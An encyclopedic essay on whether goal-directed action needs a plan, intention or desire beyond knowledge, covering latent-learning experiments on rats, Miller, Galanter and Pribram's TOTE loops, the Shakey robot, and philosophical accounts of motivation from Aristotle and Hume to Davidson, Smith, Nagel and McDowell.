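# Whether goal-directed action requires an explicit plan or intention, and why knowledge alone may not make a system act

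## Background: a rat that knows the maze

Goal-directed action is behaviour organised to bring about some outcome, such as a rat's run through a maze to a box of food. Psychologists, philosophers and robot builders disagree about what produces it. Some hold that an agent needs a plan or an intention as well as knowledge, some that a desire is enough to make it act on what it knows, and a few doubt that anything inside the agent has to serve as a plan. All of them have to account for the fact that an agent can know something without acting on it. The best-known laboratory case is an experiment on rats that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, psychologists at Berkeley, published in 1930.

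### The 1930 experiment

Tolman and Honzik put hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units, one run a day for 17 days, and counted wrong turns. One group found food in the box at the end every day. A second group never found any. The third group found the box empty for ten days, then found food there from day 11 on.

The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors. The never-fed rats improved a little, and for ten days the late-fed rats performed much like them. On day 12, after one meal in the box, the late-fed rats made about as few errors as the always-fed rats. They seem to have made fewer still over the remaining days, according to Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, and the chart in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*.

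The late-fed rats made far fewer errors on day 12 than the always-fed rats made on day 2, although each group had eaten in the box exactly once. If the rats had learned only from being fed, the two groups should have made about the same number of errors. The late-fed rats must therefore have learned much of the layout during the ten days in which their running hardly showed it. Hugh Blodgett, who ran the first experiment of this kind in 1929, had called this latent learning. According to Ormrod, Tolman thought that reward affects performance rather than learning, by making an animal more likely to use what it has already learned.

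The stimulus-response theories that dominated psychology at the time could not easily explain this. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that, in those theories, experience strengthens connections between a situation and the mechanism that generates a response. Learning is then a change in what the animal tends to do, so a rat that has learned the maze would not be expected to keep dawdling in it.

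Textbooks have often overstated the result. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and disputed their claim that the experiments proved unequivocally that animals learn without reinforcement. Jensen also rejected the claims that behavioural theories could not account for the results and that only an inner map could explain them.

The point about reinforcement has some force, because the unfed rats may have been rewarded in some other way. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, describes getting out of the maze as a small reward in itself. *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* (Croake, 1963) describes an experiment in which Claude Buxton let rats spend three nights in a 12-unit maze and lifted them out at various points, so that they would not associate the goal box with release. He then gave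 each hungry rat a few bites of food in the goal box and put it back at the entrance. The rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the goal box. Being lifted out may still have been pleasant, but it could hardly have favoured the route to the goal box over any other.

The effect does not always appear. Croake lists eight studies that found it with procedures like Blodgett's, including Blodgett's own, and two that did not. Those two used dry food pellets instead of Blodgett's wet mash, and one of them used rats that had already been in another maze experiment. These differences may explain the negative results, though explanations found after the fact deserve some suspicion.

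In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to language models, which are AI systems trained on text. They had models answer mathematics questions, then trained them on their own answers without checking whether any were right. One model's average score over six tests rose from 9.4 to 22.3. Adding a phase of reward raised it to 41.3, compared with 40.6 for the same model rewarded throughout. The parallel with the rats is loose, because the model's score more than doubled before any reward, whereas the rats' running improved very little until they were given food.

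### What the rats lacked

Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats were hungry from the first day, and on day 11 they learned that the box held food. So someone could argue that they had lacked only knowledge, and acted as soon as they knew everything relevant. The experiment shows that a rat can know the way to a place without going there, but it does not by itself show that a rat with complete knowledge would still not act.

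Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran an experiment at the University of Iowa that held rats' knowledge of a maze fixed and varied whether they were hungry or thirsty. The maze was Y-shaped, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They trained the rats when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, giving them four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. Then they made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse.

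All of these rats had received the same training. Someone with a complete list of what they had learned about the maze still could not have predicted which way a given rat would turn. The gap between knowledge and action is whatever remains to be explained about why a system acts once we have described everything it knows.

### Map, goal, desire, plan, intention, habit

Several ordinary words compete to fill the gap, and it helps to fix their meanings before the competition starts.

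A cognitive map is an inner representation of how places or events relate to one another. It can exist without being used. Someone who rides past a swimming pool on the bus every morning could probably find it on foot, but may never have reason to. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) adds that a cognitive map of places must be independent of where the animal currently is. Latent learning does not establish that rats have such a map, since a rat could also learn a sequence of left and right turns without being fed for it.

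Tolman's evidence for the map itself came largely from a different experiment, in which he and two colleagues blocked a roundabout route to food and offered rats new paths in different directions. Nineteen of 53 rats chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments of this type, including the original, and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. The evidence that rats hold knowledge they are not using is therefore stronger than the evidence that this knowledge has the form of a map, but only the first is needed to show a gap between knowing and acting.

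A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. When someone looks for lost keys, the goal is to have the keys. This shows in how they search, since they move on when a drawer is empty and stop when they find the keys. The definition leaves open whether the searcher represents the outcome internally.

A desire is a state that favours some outcomes over others and so disposes whoever has it to bring about the favoured ones. Someone who quit smoking last month may badly want a cigarette and still not light one. The desire still disposes them to smoke, but other desires or a firm resolution can outweigh it.

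A plan is a structure that specifies what to do and in what order, usually with a goal and the means to reach it. A cake recipe is a plan, but most recipes in a kitchen are never used, so a plan can be complete and still produce no action. If a plan is what turns knowledge into action, the system must somehow have adopted it.

An intention comes closer to this idea of adoption. Someone who decides on Monday to phone the dentist on Friday has an intention, and has settled whether to phone, which a mere desire leaves open. They can want to phone and also want to put it off, but they cannot sensibly intend both. The philosopher John Searle calls an intention formed before the action begins a prior intention. He contrasts it with an intention in action, which is present during the action and guides the movement, as when someone grabs a cup that is sliding off a table.

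Habit is the term most likely to cause confusion, because philosophers and animal psychologists use it differently. In philosophy, a habit is behaviour that has become automatic through repetition. A driver has such a habit if she sets out for the supermarket on Saturday and finds herself on the road to the office. Animal psychologists use the term more narrowly, for behaviour that is triggered by a cue and is insensitive to the current value of its outcome. They contrast habit with goal-directed action, which in their laboratory sense is behaviour that changes when the value of its outcome changes or when its link to that outcome changes. A skilled pianist's playing can therefore be habitual in the philosopher's sense and goal-directed in the psychologist's. Researchers can distinguish the psychologist's two categories experimentally by changing the value of a reward.

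### Three meanings of "explicit"

Many disputes about plans are about explicit plans, and people use "explicit" in at least three ways. Sometimes it means conscious, as when a hiker can tell you that she is taking the ridge to the hut. Sometimes it means written down, like a recipe. And sometimes it means that the system has a separate internal representation of the plan, which it consults when choosing what to do.

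A plan can be stored without anyone being conscious of it. A recipe forgotten in a drawer is written down, but nobody has it in mind. A car's navigation system stores a route and reads the next turn from it, though few people would call the device conscious. The route is separate from everything else the device stores because one can change it without changing the rest. Entering a new destination, for example, changes the route but not the road map.

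By comparison, a commuter might get to the station every morning by turning left because she sees the bakery, and then right because she sees the church. An observer could accurately write out her sequence of turns as a plan, but nothing in her need contain or consult that plan.

The term "cognitive map" is ambiguous in the same way. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues against nearly all recent commentators that Tolman never meant a map-like thing in the rat's head. Delmore reads the map as a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, that the psychologist used to lay out the causes of behaviour. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book established the term's modern meaning, proposed maps that exist in the brain and said this distinguished them from Tolman's.

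One of Tolman's own definitions fits Delmore's reading rather well. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1992), in a paper first published in 1946, stipulated that under certain conditions "x expects food at location L" is true exactly when "x runs down path P" is true. Under those conditions, a rat could not, by definition, expect the food and stay put. This closes the gap between expectation and action without explaining how an expectation makes a rat move, and the rival theorist Edwin Guthrie complained that roughly this explanation was missing from Tolman's theory.

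From here on, "explicit" has the third meaning. An explicit plan is one that the system represents separately and consults to select its actions, whether or not it is conscious of doing so.

### Three questions

If a rat knows the way through a maze and does not go, it does not follow that the rat lacked a plan, or that a rat that does go must have a plan in its head. Drawing these conclusions confuses three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

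One question is whether knowledge is enough for action. The behavior of Spence and Lippitt's rats suggests that it is not, unless hunger counts as knowledge about the state of the rat's own body. Anyone who counts it that way would have to explain why knowing this fact makes the rat go down the left arm, when most of the facts it knows don't make it go anywhere.

If knowledge alone does not make a rat act, the obvious candidate for what is missing is something like a desire, since Spence and Lippitt varied the rats' hunger and thirst. But their experiment does not show that desire is the only other requirement. The result would have been the same if a hungry rat also had to form an intention to go left, or a plan for getting there.

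The remaining question is whether whatever turns knowledge into action must be explicit. Suppose a rat runs all 14 units of Tolman and Honzik's maze without a mistake. It may have the whole series of turns ready before it leaves the start. Or it may use its knowledge of the maze at each junction to pick the arm nearer to the food, without representing the series of turns anywhere. The rat would make zero errors either way, so finding out which it did requires a cleverer test of behaviour or a look inside the system.

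The answers matter for AI because developers can already train systems that know a great deal. Whether such a system will pursue outcomes nobody assigned to it depends on what it needs besides knowledge in order to act, and on whether training can add that without anyone noticing.

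## The view that knowledge needs a plan

The argument for plans grew out of a criticism of Tolman's theory. In 1935 Edwin Guthrie, a stimulus-response theorist at the University of Washington, complained that signs in the theory make a rat realise, judge and form hypotheses, but never make it act. He said the rat was left "buried in thought", and that the theory did not explain whether it would reach the food box. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) accepted this complaint in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, although they agreed with Tolman on most other things. They concluded that an animal needs a plan as well as a cognitive map.

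### Guthrie's complaint and Tolman's replies

Tolman described rats that had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string, and he held that they had come to expect food from pulling. In *Tolman on Associative Learning* (1937), Guthrie tried to explain the rats' movements without referring to their thoughts. He argued that a hungry rat already does several useful things before any training. It pulls back if someone slides the pan away while its foot is on the edge, scrabbles after a pan that is moving out of reach, and seizes a string that someone jiggles. A trainer can use these reactions to entice the rat into pulling, and can move the pan a little further away each time, up to 50 cm. On Guthrie's account, the rat later pulls without enticement when it is hungry and sees the string, because it has pulled in those circumstances before.

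On this account, the rat learns to make a movement in a situation, so there is no step from knowing to moving to explain. Guthrie pointed out that Tolman needed an extra principle for that step. Under this principle, an animal with an expectation tends, "given the proper conditions of motivation", to treat the nearer object as a way to reach or avoid the more distant one.

The clause about motivation means that Tolman's theory covered motivation as well as knowledge. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits Tolman as the first to recognise that psychologists must be able to study purpose, as well as knowledge, by experiment. *Edward Tolman*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, lists demand and appetite beside hypotheses among the inner variables he used. But the extra principle is only that a suitably motivated animal will tend to do the suitable thing. It does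 not explain how, and Guthrie had found that explanation missing.

Tolman, in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), conceded a good deal and did not defend the principle. It seemed to him that the rats first pulled the string in because they had just acquired the expectation, though he admitted that this was "pretty awful anthropomorphism". He meant by an expectation only a "set" for a certain sequence of objects, which needed neither words nor consciousness. His best point was that latent learning is hard to explain if, as Guthrie held, rats learn by making the right movement.

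This is a serious problem for Guthrie's alternative, but it does not answer his complaint. Saying that the rat pulls because it expects food assumes that the expectation leads to pulling, without explaining how.

Tolman came closer to an answer in *Principles of performance* (1955), which added needs and values to expectations. In this theory, how strongly an animal tends to do something depends on what it expects to get, how much it needs that kind of thing, and how much it values the particular thing available. The theory can predict which way Spence and Lippitt's rats will turn, because hunger gives weight to the expectation of food and thirst to the expectation of water. But it gives only the strength of a tendency, without specifying the series of movements a rat needs to make.

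### The hungry rat with a map

Five years later, Miller and his co-authors still thought that nobody had answered Guthrie adequately. In *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of their book, they quoted Tolman's comparison of the brain to a map control room. In his account, incoming signals form a rough map, which "finally determines what responses, if any, the animal will finally release". They agreed that something like a map comes between stimulus and response, but they asked how a map could determine what an animal does.

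Miller and his co-authors wrote that cognitive theorists find it obvious that a hungry rat with the food box on its map will go there and eat, so they see nothing more to explain. They replied that the gap from knowledge to action may look smaller than the gap from stimulus to action, but is "still there, still indefinitely large". Textbooks still assume that knowledge leads to action. In Ormrod's summary of Tolman, an organism that has learned that some behaviour leads to a certain result then acts to achieve it.

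They also offered an explanation of why Tolman overlooked this gap between knowledge and action. He watched a rat run to the food and inferred that it had a mental map of where the food was. Having inferred the map from the running, he could easily feel that he had also explained how the map led to the running. But the rat needs some internal process to get from its map to its running, and Tolman's inference does not describe that process.

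A map that shows the way to the food also shows the way back to the entrance, and it would be just as useful to a rat that wanted to avoid the food. Hunger makes the box the destination, but it does not determine that the rat should turn before it runs, stop when it reaches the box, or lower its head before it bites. So the map lacks both a way to select an outcome and a way to put the movements for reaching it in the right order. Since the rat is already hungry, the argument is mainly about the ordering of movements.

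*Images and Plans* extends the point to Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. Köhler thought an animal showed insight when it produced a complete solution that took account of the whole layout of the situation, as when a chimpanzee sees how to stack boxes under a hanging banana. Miller and his co-authors allowed that the animal may need to grasp the layout, but they denied that this explains the stacking, because the chimpanzee could see exactly how the boxes would bring the banana within reach and still do nothing.

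They had once heard the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley criticize Köhler in person on similar grounds. Lashley told him that his position was rather like a new bridge at Dyea, Alaska. Workers had blasted nine miles of road along the cliffs to reach the bridge, and on the far side there was only underbrush with a few bear trails.

Guthrie's complaint led him to drop the map. Miller and his co-authors responded to the same complaint by keeping the map and adding to it, and they cheerfully admitted that they were asking for "even more theoretical luggage".

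### Image, Plan and loop

The book divides what an animal needs into an Image and a Plan. The Image is everything the organism has learned about itself and its world, including values as well as facts. A Plan is any process inside the organism that is hierarchical and can control the order of its operations. Miller and colleagues thought a Plan was to an organism much what a program is to a computer. The organism executes a Plan when that Plan is controlling what it does. In the developmental psychologist Lois Bloom's summary of the view, our actions depend on what we know and on how we use it in a plan for acting.

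"Hierarchical" means that the steps of a Plan can have steps of their own. In an example from *Images and Plans*, someone decides while brushing their teeth to answer a pile of letters after lunch. At that point they need only the name of the activity, not the details. After lunch they divide it into reading a letter, writing a reply, addressing an envelope and finding a stamp, and they divide each of these into hand movements.

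The smallest unit of a Plan is a loop called the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE. It was proposed as a replacement for the reflex arc, in which a stimulus triggers a response and the process ends. A TOTE begins with a test that compares the present state with a required state. If the two differ, the organism performs an operation and tests again, repeating this until they match. The loop then exits, and control passes to whatever comes next in the Plan.

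Their standard example is hammering a nail. As *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* explains it, the test for exit is whether the nail is flush with the surface. If the nail sticks up, the person hammers. But hammering is itself made up of smaller loops. In the lifting loop the test is whether the hammer is up, and the person raises it until it is. In the striking loop the person brings the hammer down until it has landed. Suppose that the nail starts 20 mm above the wood and each full blow drives it in by 8 mm:

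| Outer test: the nail | Inner test: the hammer | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm above the wood | down | lift |
| | up | strike |
| 12 mm above the wood | down | lift |
| | up | strike |
| 4 mm above the wood | down | lift |
| | up | strike |
| flush | no test | exit |

The outer loop pauses while the person lifts the hammer and strikes. Control then returns to it, and the person looks at the nail again. The person strikes three times, but the Plan doesn't specify the number of blows. In harder wood the same Plan would produce five blows or ten, whereas a fixed list of three lifts and three strikes would leave the nail sticking out.

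A rat's run through the maze can have the same form. The outermost test is whether food is within reach, and the rat keeps travelling until it is. At each junction, an inner loop turns the rat until it faces the arm that leads towards the food, and another keeps it running until the next junction. The Image supplies the information about which arm to take, and the Plan uses that information at the right moment. This account improves on "the rat knows where the food is, so it goes there", because an engineer could build a machine that worked this way.

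Engineers had been building something similar. Much of the scheme came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs of the 1950s proved theorems and solved puzzles. One of their main methods was means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same method to the subgoal.

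Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) describes a later use of the method in Shakey, a robot that researchers at Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s. Shakey moved through a set of rooms and pushed objects from one to another. Its planning program, STRIPS, took a stated goal and searched for actions that would produce it, then for actions that would produce the conditions those actions required, working backwards until it reached the robot's current situation. For instance, to get a box into the next room, the robot must push it there, which requires being beside the box, which requires driving over to it.

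### How little a Plan may be

The test-operate-test-exit (TOTE) loop is so simple that even a thermostat runs one. The thermostat tests whether the room is colder than the setting, turns on the heater if it is, keeps testing, and turns the heater off when the room is warm enough. But a simple thermostat probably doesn't have a Plan, because a Plan controls the order of operations and the thermostat has only one operation.

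A gas furnace is a harder case. When the thermostat signals for heat, the furnace's controller starts a fan and waits until a switch confirms that air is flowing. Then it heats the igniter, opens the gas valve and checks for a flame. If there is no flame, it shuts the valve and tries again. These are small loops inside a larger one that ends when the room is warm, and together they control the order of a sequence of operations. The furnace meets the definition except that it is not an organism, and that exception can hardly matter much when Plans are also likened to computer programs.

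In an old furnace, the wiring of the relays and timers makes each step follow the last, and no part holds a list of the steps. So something can have a Plan in the 1960 sense without having an explicit plan. If the argument about the hungry rat succeeds, it establishes that the rat needs some organised way of controlling its movements, but not that it needs an explicit plan. Hardly anyone denies that it needs such control, and Guthrie could have accepted it.

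The definition excludes the commuter who steers by the bakery and the church, who need not have a Plan for her turns because the street determines their order. But it is still broad. Miller and colleagues counted instincts as inherited Plans, and habits as Plans that had become automatic. By that standard, a rat running purely from habit is executing a Plan as much as a rat that has just worked out the route.

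Phil Agre, an AI researcher, thought the book was loose in a different way. In his part of the panel paper *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), he takes its central thesis to be that behaviour has the structure it has because the organism is executing a Plan with that same structure. He thinks the book runs together two accounts of how this happens. If the organism takes a complete plan from memory, or builds one, and then carries it out whole, that explains the structure of its behaviour but makes the organism almost entirely inflexible. If it assembles the plan a piece at a time as circumstances change, that explains its flexibility, but the plan no longer explains the structure. Agre grants that some complex combination might be possible, but denies that the two accounts can explain both structure and flexibility at once.

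The hammering example suggests that this is a little too strong. The nested loops give hammering its structure, and the tests let the number of blows vary, but this flexibility is narrow. If the head flies off the hammer, the lifting and striking loops are no longer useful, and the person has to find a different way to drive the nail.

James Firby's contribution to the same panel offers a partial remedy. His robot plans are lists of tasks, each with a test for whether it is satisfied and several methods for different circumstances. The system picks an unsatisfied task and a method that suits the situation, and repeats the task as often as necessary. This is close to a TOTE with a choice of operations, although someone still has to supply the methods. Agre, working with David Chapman, went further and tried to do without plans as the cause of action.

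### What sets a plan going

Even if the rat has a complete Plan for reaching the food box, it could still stay where it is, so Guthrie's complaint about the map also applies to the Plan. Giving the rat a second plan for using the first wouldn't help, because it could fail to use that too. Gilbert Ryle had raised a similar regress in 1949 against the idea that intelligent action always follows from thinking about a rule.

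One reply is that a Plan, as the book defines it, is a process. Grafman, Spector and Rattermann later defined a plan differently, as a structured series of events that generally contains one or more goals. A series of events can be stored in memory for years without being used, but a process that is controlling the rat's legs must be active. However, Miller and colleagues also wrote that an organism can learn a Plan, which then belongs to its Image, and they needed a separate notion of execution to describe when a Plan takes control. A learned Plan that the rat is not executing is therefore one more thing the rat knows, and the theory still has to explain how the rat gets from knowing to acting, which is the gap the Plan was supposed to close.

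Computers show how the regress can end. A processor carries out the next instruction because of how its circuits work, without looking up a further instruction telling it to. In Shakey, too, one program, STRIPS, produced the plan and another, PLANEX, supervised its execution. *Plans and Situated Actions* quotes Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot, as saying that a program that solves formal problems is essentially done when it has constructed a plan, but a robot must treat execution as a major part of every task.

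PLANEX did this job rather loosely. It updated its record of the robot's position as if each step of the plan had produced the corresponding movement, and added a margin of error. It used a camera to check the real position only when the accumulated error grew large enough. Still, the plan led to action because the engineers had written a program to run it.

If a built-in mechanism can end the regress for plans, however, Tolman could appeal to one for maps. Perhaps rats have evolved so that hunger, together with a map showing food, makes them move towards the food. His extra principle amounts to this. Miller and his co-authors could not fault him for relying on a mechanism that consults nothing further, since their own theory also needs one somewhere. They could rightly fault him for not describing it, but a plan is then only one thing the mechanism might use. A system could also act on its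 map directly, choosing one movement at a time.

Miller and colleagues define an intention as the unfinished part of a Plan that the organism has already begun to execute, so an intention cannot be what starts the Plan. A woman who has wrapped and addressed a parcel intends to post it, since posting it is what remains of her Plan. The definition explains how she can intend to queue at the post office without wanting to, because queuing is one of the remaining steps. It also fits with interruptions. Altmann and Trafton (2002) describe how people often have to suspend a goal and resume it later, sometimes because they must reach a subgoal first. If the telephone rings while the woman is looking for her coat, the rest of the Plan is still unfinished when she hangs up, so she still intends to post the parcel.

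But on this definition an intention exists only once a Plan is under way, so it cannot be what starts the Plan. The definition is also hard to apply to someone who decides on Monday to phone the dentist on Friday and has done nothing about it yet. If she began executing a Plan when she made the decision, then a Plan can begin without any of its operations taking place, and "executing" a Plan no longer means that the Plan controls what she is doing.

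*Intentions and programs* treats intentions as plans in the 1960 sense, arranged in a hierarchy from the things people ordinarily talk about down to the activity of neurons. It argues that below some threshold we can still describe what is happening but can no longer speak of intentions. That seems right, since someone hammering intends to drive in the nail, and probably intends to lift the hammer, but does not intend to fire a particular nerve cell in the arm. The loop has the same form at every level, so something else must determine where the threshold lies.

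*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* argues that nothing has to start a Plan, because a living creature is always doing something and is always executing some Plan as it does so. The sensible question is therefore which Plan it executes, not why it executes one at all. This removes part of the puzzle. Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats were already wandering about the maze, so nothing had to turn their knowledge into movement. After the food appeared, they did something different there. The answer works less well for Shakey, which had no plan to carry out until someone stated a goal.

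Even in rats, Plans do not explain the choice between Plans. All of Spence and Lippitt's rats could have had one Plan for getting to the food and another for getting to the water, whichever one they carried out. Miller and colleagues said that such choices depend on values, which they had placed in the Image along with facts. So in their theory, what determines the rat's choice is part of what they called its knowledge, though most philosophers would call it a desire.

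## The view that knowledge needs a desire, and its opponents

The case for treating values as something other than knowledge goes back at least to Aristotle. In *De Anima*, written around 350 BC, he asked which part of the soul makes an animal move from place to place. He argued that it could not be the senses, because many animals perceive things but stay in one spot all their lives. It could not be the intellect either, because a person can know medicine without healing anyone, which means something besides the knowledge must produce the healing.

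People who resist temptation pose a difficulty for the view that appetite produces movement, since they have an appetite and do not act on it. Aristotle answered by counting wish, the kind of desire that goes with reasoning, as a form of appetite. Someone who refuses a third glass of wine because she has to work in the morning then has two appetites, and she acts on her wish to be fit for work. He concluded that intellect never produces movement without appetite, but that appetite can produce movement against reasoning.

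In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle asked why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He held that when someone reasons about what to do, two premises, one about something good and the other about something possible, lead to an action, whereas in geometry two premises lead to a further belief. A thirsty man wants to drink, sees that this is drink, and drinks at once, provided nothing prevents him. He does not need to think "so I should now drink" first.

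Aristotle tried to explain how wanting a drink could move an arm, the kind of mechanism Guthrie found missing in Tolman. He compared animals to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases levers and sets the strings going. He thought, wrongly, that a perception or an idea heats or chills the region around the heart, which makes parts of the body swell or shrink.

### Hume on reason and passion

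The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version of the view that knowledge needs a desire to produce action, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Knowledge of causes also has no influence on us "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us". For example, a visitor to a disused signal box may know which lever moves which set of points but pull none of them, because the result doesn't matter to him.

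Reasoning still changes what people do. If you convince Hume that the fruit he longs for tastes bad, he will stop longing for it. But on his account, the belief only redirects an impulse that came from wanting something that tastes good. He inferred that reason, which he called "the slave of the passions", cannot hold back a passion by itself, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

But people often act without feeling any passion. Hume replied that some passions, such as kindness to children, are calm, and that we mistake them for reason because we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. This is plausible, but if a calm desire need not feel like anything, we cannot tell by introspection that it was there, and Hume's followers need some other argument that it must have been.

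Hume's followers hold the Humean theory of motivation, which says that an agent needs a desire as well as a belief to act, and that the two are distinct states. Hume himself may not have held this theory. Constantine Sandis concludes in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* that Hume cannot take part in the modern debate at all.

### The belief-desire pair

The standard modern account comes from a 1963 paper by Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, passing fancies and lifelong cravings. A man who flips a switch, for instance, wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

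Many philosophers of the time thought that such a pair makes sense of an action without causing it. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows he ought to signal by raising his arm, but raises it to wave to a friend. He had a reason to signal, but according to Davidson he did not act for that reason because it did not cause his arm to go up.

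A belief and a desire can cause what someone does without making it intentional. Davidson later showed this with a climber who wants to be rid of his companion and is so unnerved by the desire that he lets go of the rope. Davidson had also expected to explain intending easily in terms of belief and desire, but he came to think that intending was the more basic notion.

None of this shows that one of the pair must be a desire, since both might be beliefs. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued that one of them must be, using an idea called direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should be changed to fit it. A thermostat's thermometer reading is a simple counterpart of a belief, so if it shows 15°C in a room at 18°C, the reading is wrong. The dial setting is the counterpart of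 a desire. If it is set to 20°C in the same room, the heater comes on to warm the room, and the setting doesn't need correcting.

Smith argued that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and that such a state is a desire. He explained the metaphor of fit in terms of dispositions. If someone sees that the window is shut, her belief that it is open tends to disappear, whereas her desire that it be open tends to stay and lead her to open it.

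Philip Pettit replied within months, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's arguments do not settle the matter. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, holds that the metaphor of direction of fit cannot settle it either. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the blunter worry that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action trivially involves a desire. The same worry applies to Davidson's long list of pro attitudes and to Aristotle's decision to count wish as appetite.

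However, the theory does make a falsifiable claim that what motivates an agent can vary while all its beliefs about the world stay the same. Spence and Lippitt's experiment is good evidence for this claim, at least in rats.

### Two arms and a flat value

Economists and decision theorists express the belief-desire pair as a formula. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, makes the connection himself: one multiplies the agent's expectations about means by how desirable the outcome is. A chooser picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

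EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The probabilities represent what the agent believes, and the utilities represent what it wants.

Take a maze with two arms. The left arm holds food nine times in ten and is otherwise empty, and the right arm holds water eight times in ten and is otherwise empty. Three rats know these probabilities equally well:

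| Rat | U(food) | U(water) | U(empty) | EU of left | EU of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Thirsty | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| Indifferent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The hungry rat goes left and the thirsty rat goes right. For the indifferent rat, each arm scores 5, and so does staying at the entrance. Learning that the left arm always holds food and the right arm always holds water would not change these scores. The probabilities of an act's outcomes add up to 1, so when every outcome has the same value *c*, the act scores *c* × 1 = *c* whatever the probabilities are.

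Knowledge matters as much as value in the formula. If a hungry rat thinks food is equally likely in either arm of a maze, and expects nothing else from either, the formula also rates the two arms equally.

A rat that values every outcome equally can still move. A simple program that compares the arms in order and picks the first one with the highest score would send it left every time. But the rat would still go left if someone moved the food to the right, so this would not be goal-directed action in the laboratory sense. When all the values are equal, what the rat knows doesn't affect which way it goes.

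*The hierarchically mechanistic mind* criticises such formulas because theorists define the best behaviour as whatever obtains the most value, and define value as whatever the best behaviour maximises. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers an animal's utilities from its choices and then uses them to explain those same choices, but it does not apply to Spence and Lippitt, who made their rats hungry or thirsty before observing which way they went.

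### Beliefs that motivate

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can truly say that she wanted to, but he denied that the desire must have been there first. Some desires, like hunger, simply come over us, while others arise because we recognise a reason, which then explains the desire.

Suppose a woman learns that her firm will send her to Italy next year, and she starts learning Italian. A Humean would explain this by a standing desire for her own future good. Nagel replied that her concern for her future comes from understanding that she is the person who will be living in Italy, not from an extra desire that she might happen to lack. He argued that concern for other people likewise comes from understanding that they are as real as oneself.

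*Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (John McDowell, 1978) applies a similar idea to virtue. Two guests at a party may both notice that a third is shy and miserable, but only one goes over to talk. The Humean says that they have the same beliefs and different desires. McDowell would say that they understand the situation differently. The kind guest sees the other's misery as calling for a response, and on McDowell's view, seeing it that way is enough to move her. Adding that she wanted to help only repeats that her understanding moved her.

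This has the advantage of matching how people deliberate, since they mostly think about the shy guest and not about their own desires. But Humeans can also accept that people deliberate this way. Smith recalls a paper he wrote with Pettit, in which the desire and belief cause the action from the background while the person attends only to the other's need.

Smith also thought it incoherent for one state to have both directions of fit, because a person who saw that something was not so would have to both lose the state and keep it. The obvious answer is that the two directions concern different things. The kind guest's belief that she ought to help has to match the facts about what she ought to do, and it also disposes her to help. Seeing that nobody is helping yet gives her no reason to drop the belief. So a belief that motivates is at least possible, and the dispute is about whether someone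 could hold that belief without being moved by it.

### When judgement stays and motivation goes

Depression seems to show that a person can judge that he ought to do something and still not be moved to do it. A depressed father may judge that his daughter's school play matters and that he ought to go, say so sincerely, and stay in bed. Last year he made the same judgement and went. If the judgement was enough by itself then, it should be enough now. Humeans conclude that the judgement moved him last year only together with a desire, which the depression has removed.

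McDowell can reply that the depression has clouded the father's view, so that he no longer fully appreciates what the play means to her. Depression may sometimes do this. But if we treat every failure to act as proof of incomplete understanding, no case could count against the theory. The view that knowledge needs a desire has the same problem if it calls everything that moves us a desire.

Jonathan Dancy, another critic of the Humean theory, had a better reply. He argued that a belief can motivate by itself on one occasion without doing so on every occasion. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, but we still say that the striking lit it. Depression might remove a similar background condition, such as ordinary energy, which is not a desire because it does not favour any outcome over another.

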